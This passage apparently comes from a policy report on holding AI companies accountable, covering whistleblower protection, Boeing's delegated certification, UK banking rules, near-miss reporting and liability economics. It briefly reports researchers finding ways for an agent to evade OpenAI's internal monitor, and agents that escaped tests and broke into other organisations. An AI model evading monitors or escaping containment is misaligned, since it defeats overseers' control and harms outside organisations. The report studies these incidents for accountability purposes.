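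The researchers also warned that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had discouraged others from speaking freely. This could happen even if OpenAI was entirely in the right, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 employees know about a skipped test and that each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

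1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79.

If a dismissal frightens staff and halves each person's chance of speaking up to 2.5%, the chance that at least one does falls to 53%. If the company also tells only five people about the test, that chance falls to 12%. These figures treat employees' choices as independent, but in practice one person who speaks up may encourage others. Still, a company can become much less likely to hear about a problem without anyone ordering staff to keep quiet.

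The three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. About five weeks later, OpenAI signed the agreements with the four assessors. The agreements also settled, at least for the future, the question Korbak said he lost his job over. Approved employees can now talk to Apollo knowing that OpenAI permits it, and those without approval have a clearer warning not to. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers still found the conditions unacceptable.

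### Staff who speak together

Employees can reduce their personal risk by speaking as a group. In July 2026, staff at frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, about the competitive pressure to move too fast. A manager can fairly easily dismiss one engineer who speaks out, but couldn't dismiss hundreds of signatories without stopping the company's work. Signing also shows hesitant colleagues that others share their concerns.

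An open letter, however, can support a general policy but is unlikely to stop an imminent release. People at competing companies can all agree that the industry is moving too fast, but they can't publicly reveal that a particular model failed a particular test. An employee who knows about the failed test has to tell someone who can act on it, and is then much easier to identify.

The letter may have had some influence. Two months later, Amodei called his own essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of three competing companies publicly backed slowing down. But the Hugging Face attack also happened in those two months, and executives who already wanted a slowdown could have found the letter convenient. Its signatories could not make a company that ignored them explain itself.

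### Which warnings the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) contains the most specific protection for AI whistleblowers in the United States. As enacted in 2025, the law bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees are protected even if the report turns out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe it was true.

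The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That excludes most harms from AI. An engineer who reported that a chatbot gave teenagers dangerous dieting advice would have to rely on other laws.

The act also limits who can report and to whom. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers a skipped test may not qualify, and a contractor or an embedded evaluator would not. Protected reports can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so the act would apparently not protect an employee who reported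 only to them. Whether OpenAI dismissed the three researchers lawfully would still depend on the facts and on other employment laws.

Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on the company's response, and pass reports to its officers and directors at least quarterly. An employee who sues over retaliation first has to show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Putting this burden on the company helps employees, because they rarely have access to the messages in which managers discussed them.

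A quarterly report to directors may come too late, since a company can train and release a model between two board meetings. A fast way to warn the board committee about a pending release would work better, and companies could add one without waiting for a new law.

An older California law protects employees more broadly, but only when they report suspected lawbreaking, and releasing a poorly tested model may be legal even if it is unwise. US securities law can protect someone who reports that a company misled its investors about safety, but a company can take a dangerous risk without misleading them.

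The European Union's whistleblower rules protect more people, including contractors and former employees, and cover reports of breaches of the AI Act. They can also protect someone who goes public, for example when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act. But an employee still has to connect the danger to a breach of the law. Legal protection is also slow. A researcher may receive compensation after winning a case two years after losing a job, but the model will have been on sale for most of that time.

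### Does speaking up change a release?

Outside evaluators have changed how companies work. When OpenAI was estimating the worst harm a malicious user could do with gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, outside reviewers recommended improvements to its method. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for declining the others.

More recently, two researchers, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI was using in July 2026 to monitor its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and reported that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The Hugging Face attack also happened in July, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement was due to the researchers. OpenAI has provisionally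 agreed to let METR test its monitoring again.

Neither case shows that a warning changed a release date. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay less than four weeks after METR published its findings on faster research. The timing suggests a connection, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. There is even less public evidence about employees. They may talk to a journalist if they think executives ignored them, but they have no reason to if their warning led to an unannounced two-week delay.

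A company could provide better evidence by recording when it planned to release each model, when anyone objected, what the objector asked for and what happened next. If it added a safeguard a day after an engineer's objection and no incident had occurred in between, the engineer probably made a difference. The company would also have to record the objections it rejected, since otherwise it could publish only the flattering cases.

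A company could also run a small experiment to measure the effects of outside evaluation. If it plans 40 minor model updates over a year, it could randomly choose 20 for evaluators to examine before release, then compare how often updates in each group were delayed, which safeguards the company added, and how many serious faults users found later. If teams did not know in advance which updates the evaluators would examine, they might prepare all 40 more carefully, and the comparison would miss that benefit. Comparing all 40 with the previous year's updates would help detect it, though other changes between the two years could also affect the results.

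Major releases are too few for an experiment, so the public will have to rely on evaluators' records. Transluce has said it will publish which of its requests for access OpenAI refused. Evaluators could also publish what they asked a company to change before a release and whether it did. If a recommendation was too sensitive to describe, they could still publish its date and whether the company accepted it.

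## What can aviation and finance teach about holding people to account for risk?

Embedded evaluators have worked inside AI companies only since autumn 2026, so nobody knows yet how well the arrangement will last. Aviation and banking have dealt with similar problems for much longer, and official investigators have examined some of the failures in detail.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

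The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft may carry passengers in the United States. It does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. At Boeing, members of a special unit, who know the aircraft well but are paid by the company, approve designs, witness tests and inspect finished aircraft for the FAA.

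Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle at which the aircraft met the air, although each aircraft carried two. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

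The most detailed account of how this happened is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and managers wanted to hold down costs and keep to the schedule. In 2013 a Boeing employee representing the FAA agreed to the company's plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would attract less scrutiny and require less pilot training. In 2016 an FAA representative at Boeing raised concerns about false sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation. Colleagues dismissed these concerns or did not investigate them properly, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

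Boeing had evidence at the time that its unit was under strain. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of the more than 520 members who responded believed they had experienced undue pressure, and four fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of having two roles. When members of Congress later asked about the 39%, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasised that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure, which is much easier to achieve than making people feel safe enough to report it.

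The survey recorded people's perceptions and doesn't establish that pressure caused anyone to approve MCAS. But the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) also concluded in 2021 that Boeing's structure did not give members of the unit enough independence. Completing the required steps doesn't guarantee that a regulator understands the risks. The OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, even though the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

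A special committee that reported to the US Department of Transportation (2020) was more favourable, calling American commercial aviation a model of safety and warning that too much regulation stifles innovation. Both views could be right, since regulators may be very good at preventing familiar failures but much worse at noticing when a new feature has created a new kind of failure.

Directors also missed a chance to ask questions. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX, had urged Boeing in the summer of 2018 to pause production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive, and in February 2019 to every member of the board. No director replied, and the second aircraft crashed less than three weeks later. There is no evidence that the production problems he described caused either crash. Still, his experience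 suggests that giving AI evaluators a direct line to a company's board may achieve little unless the directors want to know what the evaluators have found.

Boeing's haste did not even save time. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, and by December 2019 about 400 finished aircraft were sitting in storage.

### What the reforms changed

Congress kept delegation but passed a law in 2020 to protect the employees who do the delegated work. The US Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) allows a civil penalty for supervisors at a maker of large airliners who interfere with a member's work for the FAA. Interference includes threats, harassment and assigning members other duties that conflict with their FAA work. According to whistleblower evidence to the Senate Commerce Committee, one employee faced such a conflict because he had to prepare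 engines to pass the same tests he was conducting for the FAA.

The law also stopped the FAA from delegating the certification of "novel or unusual" design features in critical components, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*. It repealed parts of a 2018 law that, as the Congressional Research Service explains, had directed the FAA to reduce delays partly by making full use of delegation. Separately, Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size, to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure on members of the unit (HSToday).

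The pressure continued after it became illegal. From May to July 2021, months after the law passed, the FAA interviewed members of Boeing's unit.

| When | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Members of Boeing's unit | 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure |
| Early 2020 | FAA safety staff | 49% believed that safety concerns would not be addressed; 34% named fear of retribution as a reason people don't report them |
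| May to July 2021 | Members of Boeing's unit | 35% had concerns that their environment did not support the unit's authority |

*Surveys and interviews about pressure and reporting. The 2016 and 2020 figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The questions differed, so the percentages do not measure a trend.*

World of Aviation reported the 2021 figure. Ian Won, acting manager of the FAA office that oversees Boeing, wrote that the company's culture appeared to hinder members from "communicating openly with the FAA", according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

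By 2024 Boeing had reorganised the unit so that members answered to different managers. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* examined the results through more than 250 interviews. The panel thought the new structure was better but found that managers could still retaliate when setting salaries or ranking staff for furloughs. Some engineers officially had new supervisors but still reported to their old ones. When the panel asked for figures on whether the company's reforms were working, Boeing did not provide any. Product safety determined only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

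The FAA recently ran a more informative check by comparing Boeing's work with its own. In 2019 it had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, for the 737 MAX. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks for some aircraft. The FAA (2026) found that production quality over eight months was comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates, and it returned the whole job to Boeing in July 2026. The inspector general had earlier urged the FAA to set measurable criteria before returning such powers, according to a Senate Commerce Committee letter.

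Comparing the alternating weeks cannot reveal faults that both sets of inspectors missed, and Boeing's staff had good reason to be careful while the FAA was comparing them. The comparison also tested whether Boeing builds aircraft correctly, whereas MCAS was a design problem. The FAA has kept closer control of design. For the MAX-7, another version of the aircraft, it performed or directly reviewed much of the safety-critical work. The FAA (2026) approved the MAX-7 in August after almost a decade, but closer oversight explains only part of the delay, which included time to redesign an engine part that could overheat.

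### Delegation at an AI company

People who review models inside AI companies are in much the same position as Boeing's unit, because their employer wants to launch the product they are judging. A company could protect them by taking decisions about their pay, promotion and redundancy away from executives responsible for launches, and by later asking the reviewers who really makes those decisions. It could also copy the alternating weeks by having its own staff and outside evaluators take turns examining routine model updates. If the outsiders kept finding more faults than the staff did, the company would know that its internal reviews were too weak.

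The powers behind aviation oversight are harder to copy. The US Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* allowed the expert panel to enter Boeing's premises, interview its employees and read unredacted records. It also confirms that the FAA can limit, suspend or end a manufacturer's delegated powers. METR and the other embedded evaluators see what AI companies agree to show them and cannot withdraw permission to release a model.

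Aviation regulators can also compare most of an aircraft with standards that engineers have agreed on over decades. MCAS caused trouble partly because it was new, and almost everything in a frontier model is new. A government that refused to delegate the checking of novel features would have to check nearly all of an AI model itself, and would need far more experts than it could easily hire.

### Bankers with their names on the risk

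Through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, British regulators have tried to make individual executives answerable for what happens in their part of a bank. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) traces the regime to *Changing Banking for Good*, a report that followed the financial crisis and a scandal over rigged interest rates. The regime took effect for banks in March 2016 and for insurers in December 2018, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*.

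Regulators must approve a bank's most senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but only if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A bad outcome can therefore lead to an investigation, but it is not enough to justify a penalty. The written statement also makes it harder for a manager to claim that someone else was responsible for a failure.

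The Prudential Regulation Authority (2020), which supervises banks and insurers, evaluated the regime by surveying firms, interviewing practitioners and questioning its own supervisors. About 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the 120 firms surveyed were less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 institutions concerned.

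In the survey, firms were telling their own regulator whether its rules worked, and they could guess which answer it hoped for. This matters more than the sample size. The survey also could not separate the regime's effect from other changes in banking since the crisis.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and concluded that banks had become more cautious about taking risks, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks and their senior figures*. The association had an interest in presenting its members as reformed. Even if its conclusion was right, the survey doesn't show whether managers refused only reckless trades or also turned down sound loans to unusual new businesses.

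The regime's other drawbacks are easier to identify. Firms and regulators had to spend money setting it up, although the regulator thought the work was now paying off (Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, 2020). In the same evaluation, the regulator identified a lack of diversity in recruitment as an unintended consequence (DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*), which could happen if firms preferred to hire people who had already held the same job and been approved for it. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025), the British government proposed reducing the burden on firms while keeping the regime's overall effect. Regulators had already begun to decide applications faster.

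Public fines for senior managers have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The case most like an AI release involved TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and left many unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier running the system, including checking that the supplier was ready.

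TSB itself had paid £48.65 million, nearly 600 times as much. The smaller fine may have worried other technology executives more, because it fell on a named individual. It also came five years after the launch, which is longer than most frontier models stay in use. It is hard to tell whether fines are rare because executives are behaving better or because regulators find it too difficult to prove what a reasonable person would have done.

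### Naming executives at an AI company

An AI company could adopt the written statements of responsibility without waiting for a law. One executive might be responsible for keeping model weights secure, another for monitoring AI agents, and a third for deciding whether a model is ready for release. When several people run different parts of safety, as at OpenAI, someone would also need to be responsible for the combined risk. Each statement should list what the executive has the power to stop, or the executive could become another moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they couldn't prevent.

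The British regime depends on a regulator that already supervises banks closely and has set rules that a bank can be shown to have broken. Supervisors also have some basis for judging whether an executive took "reasonable steps", because they have seen how hundreds of other banks handle the same risk. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they disagree about how much testing is enough. If they all did too little, an executive could defend it as normal practice. A company could make that defence harder by writing down the required tests before training begins, then asking the executive to explain any that were missed.

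### Reporting mistakes without being punished

Airliners rarely crash, but pilots, mechanics and engineers make small mistakes all the time. Other people can learn from those mistakes only if someone admits to them. American pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. If a pilot accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually imposes no penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The FAA also runs reporting programmes jointly with companies and unions, and US law prevents it from publishing safety information that people submit voluntarily.

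These systems reflect an idea called just culture, which the psychologist James Reason described as part of a wider safety culture. An organisation with a just culture punishes recklessness and deliberate violations but not honest mistakes. A mechanic who misreads a worn label and fits the wrong part should be able to report the mistake without being punished, but one who signs for an inspection that never happened should not expect protection, even if the aircraft lands without trouble. Managers are supposed to judge what the person did and knew, regardless of how much damage followed.

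Boeing's experience suggests that people hold back safety concerns when they doubt that they will be protected for raising them. The FAA expert panel found that employees did not trust the anonymity of Speak Up, the company's reporting system. A manager who decided someone's pay and promotion might also investigate that person's report, and some employees hesitated to report safety concerns for fear of retaliation. Most employees preferred to tell their own manager informally, but the panel could not verify that anyone recorded these concerns or resolved them systematically.

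Fear is probably only part of why people stay silent. In the survey of FAA staff, more people believed that safety concerns would go unaddressed than named retribution as a reason for silence. Boeing did not consistently tell employees what happened to their reports. If people think reporting is pointless, removing the penalties may not persuade them to do it.

This evidence comes from employee surveys and interviews. It would be stronger if a company had changed its penalties at some sites and counted reports at all of them. The panel did note that confidential, non-punitive systems had provided useful safety information at other companies, and it recommended extending Boeing's joint programme with the FAA to every site.

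### Does immunity make people careless?

Critics can reasonably reply that people take less care when they know a mistake will cost them nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers make 100 honest mistakes a month and report 10% of them when they fear punishment. With protection they report 60%, but they also become slightly careless and make 110 mistakes. The company now hears about

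0.6 × 110 = 66

mistakes instead of 10. It has ten more mistakes and 56 more chances to find out why they happen. If investigating those reports prevents more than ten mistakes a month, and the mistakes are equally serious, protection makes the company safer. If the reports sit unread, the company has become more careless for nothing.

Immunity could also let serious misconduct go unpunished, since a reckless engineer can describe almost anything as an honest mistake. Whoever judges the case can make the opposite error, because knowing that an accident followed can make an ordinary decision look reckless. The expert panel wanted Boeing's investigations to be independent enough for employees to trust. Independence would help with both problems, because an investigator outside the team has less reason to protect a friend or punish a critic.

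Just culture and the British banking rules could be combined to protect people who report problems and to hold to account those who ignore the reports. An engineer could have immunity for admitting to a badly configured test, while a named executive remained answerable for what the company did next. Under such a system, Boeing's directors would have had to explain why nobody answered Pierson's letters.

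### Near misses in AI development

AI companies already have plenty of small incidents to learn from. An engineer may accidentally leave an agent connected to the internet, or a monitor may miss a suspicious action that a colleague notices later. A company that promised not to punish honest mistakes like these would probably hear about more of them.

AI companies could also learn from each other if a neutral body collected reports and removed names, as NASA does for pilots. A flaw in how one laboratory isolates its agents may well exist at another. The body would need to prevent companies from using it to hide embarrassing incidents. The public can be told that an agent broke into someone's website without being told the engineer's name.

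Near misses are especially valuable when disasters are rare. Suppose one training run in 1,000 leads to a serious failure and the industry does 100 large runs a year. It would expect one serious failure every ten years on average. If there were 50 near misses for each failure, it would have about five a year to study.

AI companies might still learn less from those five than airlines would from five near misses. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft thousands of times a day for decades, so a report from one crew can help the next. AI companies replace their models within months, and the next model may fail in a new way. Reports about permissions, monitoring and rushed decisions will probably stay useful longer, because companies tend to keep the same staff and computer systems when they change the model.

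## Does legal liability make companies safer, and does it slow innovation?

A court order to pay for harm is harder for a company to ignore than a near miss or an auditor's warning. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about whether the threat of liability makes companies more careful or just less willing to try anything new.

### Negligence and strict liability

The usual rule is negligence, under which a company that harms someone has to pay only if it took less care than the law requires. Strict liability makes a company pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts mostly reserve it for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

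The economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that either rule can produce the right amount of care. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident does. The best choice for society as a whole is the x that minimises

x + p(x) × h.

A strictly liable company pays both parts of this sum, so it chooses the same x out of self-interest. If a court applying a negligence rule requires exactly that much care, the company also spends x, because spending less risks having to pay for an accident and spending more gains it nothing.

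In the release example at the start, tests costing $4 million cut the risk of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, a company that can pay in full expects to lose $20 million if it skips the tests and $14 million if it runs them. Under negligence, if a court would accept the tests as adequate care, the company expects to lose $20 million without them and only $4 million with them. The company therefore runs the tests under both rules.

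The rules differ in who bears the risk that remains after testing. Each tested release still carries an expected harm of $10 million, which falls on the victims under negligence. Suppose a model is worth only $5 million, both to the company and to society as a whole. Under negligence, the company makes $1 million after paying for the tests, so it releases the model, even though the release costs society $9 million more than it is worth. Strict liability would stop that release because the company would have to pay for the harm. It could also stop a beneficial release, such as a model that helps scientists find new medicines, because the company would pay for all of the harm but earn only part of the model's value.

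Under both strict liability and negligence, a court must establish what harm the company caused, but under negligence it must also decide how much testing was enough and find out how much the company did. Some kinds of care leave little evidence. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, and an AI company's equivalent might be how closely its engineers read a model's transcripts. Strict liability gives companies a reason to take this care even when no court could observe it. If courts judge care unreliably, companies under negligence may take too much care to avoid losing cases they should win.

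American courts would not automatically apply strict liability to AI. According to Shavell (2018), they require an activity to be uncommon and to be very dangerous even when people take reasonable care. A court might find that training a frontier model is uncommon, since only a few companies do it, but it could hardly call using a chatbot uncommon. Shavell thinks it is a mistake to require that an activity be uncommon, because common activities can be dangerous too.

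### When a company cannot pay

These incentives weaken if an accident would cost more than the company has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

| What the company can pay | Strict liability, no tests | Strict liability, tests | Negligence, no tests | Negligence, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $20 million | $14 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| $300 million | $6 million | $7 million | $6 million | $4 million |
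| $200 million | $4 million | $6 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| $100 million | $2 million | $5 million | $2 million | $4 million |

*The company's expected costs in the release example, including the tests. The negligence columns assume that a company that skipped the tests would have to pay for all the harm, up to the limit of what it has.*

A company with $200 million can pay at most 0.2 of a $1 billion harm. Under strict liability, it would delay the release to run the tests only if its share were above 0.4, which would require more than $400 million, so it skips them. Under negligence, it would need only a little more than $200 million for testing to be worthwhile, because running the tests removes its liability. Strict liability is therefore not always the tougher rule in practice.

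The largest AI companies could pay $1 billion in damages, but many start-ups that build products on their models could not pay $10 million. A rich company could also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with little money, unless courts were willing to hold the parent company liable.

Insurance can help if the insurer checks how careful its customers are. Ignoring overheads, $1 billion of cover would cost $20 million for an untested release and $10 million for a tested one, so an insured company would save money by spending $4 million on tests. But a company with $200 million would not buy this cover voluntarily, since it expects to lose only $4 million if it skips both the insurance and the tests. A government could make insurance a condition of release.

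Insurers would then have to set prices with almost no history of AI disasters to base them on. They might also face thousands of claims at once if many customers relied on the same faulty model. And if an insurer charged every company the same price because it couldn't judge how well each one tested, insured companies would have less reason to test than uninsured ones. Liability insurance has been unstable even for familiar products. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi, 2012) recounts how insurers raised their rates and sometimes refused cover during the American liability crisis of the 1980s.

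No insurer could cover the worst disasters, and there might be nobody left to compensate. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones. Suppose a serious accident whose damages the company could afford is ten times as likely as the $1 billion disaster, with a probability of 20% without tests and 10% with them. An extra $100 million in damages after each such accident would cost the company an expected $20 million without tests and $10 million with them. Even the company with $200 million would then have a reason to test.

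The proposal would require courts to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. It would also give companies a strong reason to hide the kind of near misses that people in aviation report because they expect not to be punished. A company might report a $1 million accident honestly if it expected to pay $1 million, but hesitate if it could owe $101 million.

### Proving what caused the harm

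Suppose a disaster follows an untested release. The victims may still lose a negligence case, because the disaster might have happened even if the company had run the tests. The risk was 2% without tests and would have been 1% with them, so the probability that skipping the tests made the difference is

(2 − 1) / 2 = 50%.

Courts traditionally require a probability above 50%. Under that rule, the company would pay nothing with these figures. If the tests would have cut the risk to 0.9%, the probability would be 55% and the company would have to pay for everything.

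Shavell describes an alternative, proportional liability, in which a company pays for a share of the harm equal to the probability that it was the cause. In the example, the company would pay $500 million after a disaster. With a 2% chance of disaster, its expected payment would be $10 million, which equals the expected harm that skipping the tests adds. But the 2% and the 1% are hard to estimate. The company probably has the best estimates, but it has a reason to claim that the tests would have made little difference.

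Victims may not know which of several companies' models an attacker used. If nobody can tell, a court could divide the damages among those companies by market share. A company with an unusually safe model would then pay as much as a careless rival of the same size, so it would gain little financially from being safer.

Many victims would never sue. A fault that costs each of a million people $20 does $20 million of harm, but none of them has much reason to hire a lawyer unless they can sue as a group. One answer is to multiply the damages. If companies pay in only a quarter of the cases where they should, quadrupling the damages restores their incentive to prevent harm, as long as they can afford the larger amount.

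### What happened to research spending

In a 1993 study of large American manufacturers, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore estimated that average levels of product liability costs increased research and development spending, relative to sales, by 15%. They estimated that very high levels reduced it. A moderate threat of lawsuits may push companies to design safer products, while a severe one may make new products not worth selling.

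The study compared different firms, so it cannot firmly establish cause and effect. Companies that do a lot of research sell more new products, and new products might attract more lawsuits. Viscusi acknowledged in 2012 that the causality was difficult to sort out. He argued that juries make unpredictable awards and distrust unfamiliar technology, so liability can keep a safer new product off the market. He also cited a comparison of American states by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, which linked several limits on liability to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades.

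Other evidence is more favourable to liability. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that patents for medical devices fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits may have less reason to buy equipment that prevents injuries. Like Rubin and Shepherd's comparison, this one is valid only if the states were similar in other relevant ways.

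### The implant makers who lost their suppliers

The clearest case of liability reducing innovation began with an unsafe jaw implant. Its maker, Vitek, went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied the plastic. Many other suppliers feared similar lawsuits and stopped selling materials to implant makers.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared how patenting changed afterwards for implants and for other medical devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which were the subject of the lawsuits. Patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to those for other devices. Firms of every size patented less, though the drop was smaller for the six largest. The declines were largest among the least and the most frequently cited patents, so the industry lost potentially important inventions as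 well as marginal ones.

The suppliers themselves filed no fewer patents for the plastics involved. Implants were a small part of their business, so they could drop those customers without losing much revenue. Foreign implant makers, who could more easily find suppliers outside the United States, did not have the same decline, which suggests that the loss of materials was the main cause.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patents began to recover gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but did not subtract the benefit to patients of any injuries avoided.

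### When the manufacturers themselves are sued

Lawsuits against the makers of faulty products had a narrower effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a major lawsuit, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. The drop among competitors in that category was about half as large. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and applications returned to normal around the second year after a lawsuit ended.

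The companies did not slow down in other categories, and they did not file fewer patents. During the lawsuits, a larger share of their patents concerned safety. Devices they introduced during or after a lawsuit also had fewer reported deaths and injuries, both in total and as a share of all reported problems. But Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device, and doctors may have avoided giving devices in those categories to their sickest patients.

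Some companies seem to have delayed better products because of the lawsuits. A redesign can look like an admission that the old design was defective, so lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product before the case ends. If AI companies behaved similarly, a lawsuit might discourage them from publicly explaining how they fixed a model, even if they fixed it quickly.

Medical device companies with more public reports of device problems were more likely to face lawsuits, whereas hidden reports made no difference. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received 5.8 million reports in a database that the public could not see. Governments could therefore make liability more effective by publishing AI incident reports, but companies would then have more reason to report as little as possible.

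### How much of this applies to AI?

Galasso and Luo suggest that what happened to implant makers could also happen in AI. A frontier model, like DuPont's plastic, is a general-purpose input that thousands of smaller companies use. If a developer feared lawsuits over medical advice, it might refuse to serve medical start-ups but keep selling its model to everyone else. The developer would lose little revenue, but the start-ups might have to close.

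The comparison is limited because an AI developer has much more control over the harm than DuPont had. DuPont had not designed the implants. Unlike a plastic, an AI model can make decisions, and its developer shapes how it behaves and can often monitor and update it after release.

A seven-year lawsuit would also outlast many generations of AI models, so it could punish a company for practices it had already abandoned. AI companies keep many of their advances secret, so patent counts would be a poor measure of how liability affected their innovation. The device studies are good evidence that liability can redirect innovation as well as reduce it, but their percentages are not a sound basis for predicting its effect on AI.

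### Fines and lawsuits as of December 2026

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* compares liability with safety rules that apply before an accident. Companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks, which favours liability. Rules work better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both arguments apply to frontier AI. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) concludes that using the two together is generally better than relying on either alone.

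| Law or proposal | What it covers | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission has had powers to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Transparency duties, including following one's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | In force |
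| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Enacted, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US SAFE AI Act | Includes liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Damages rather than a fixed fine | Discussion draft |

*Penalties and proposed liability for developers of advanced AI.*

The Commission can also demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale in the EU. In October 2026 it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the case as the act's first enforcement test. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations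 could begin that month or in January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The act exempts research, so it is unclear whether it covers these incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to assess their risks properly. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers had already disputed this in October. If the lawyers are right, the act would miss some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

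The American penalties are much smaller. In the release example, a company that expects to bear a tenth of the harm will skip the tests unless it also faces an expected fine of more than $3 million. Even if the states caught every violation, California's $1 million fine for a single violation would be too small, and New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation would only make skipping the tests as expensive as running them. Bad publicity might add to the pressure. But neither law sets a standard list of tests, so a company that never promised to run a particular test might not break the law by skipping it.

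A fine also does not compensate the victims. The European Commission has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive, and Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon close part of the gap. It lets people claim compensation, without proving negligence, for harm from defective software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If the technology makes the case too difficult to prove, a court can presume that a defect caused the harm, provided the victim shows that this is likely. The directive protects individuals, so it would not have helped a company such as Hugging Face.

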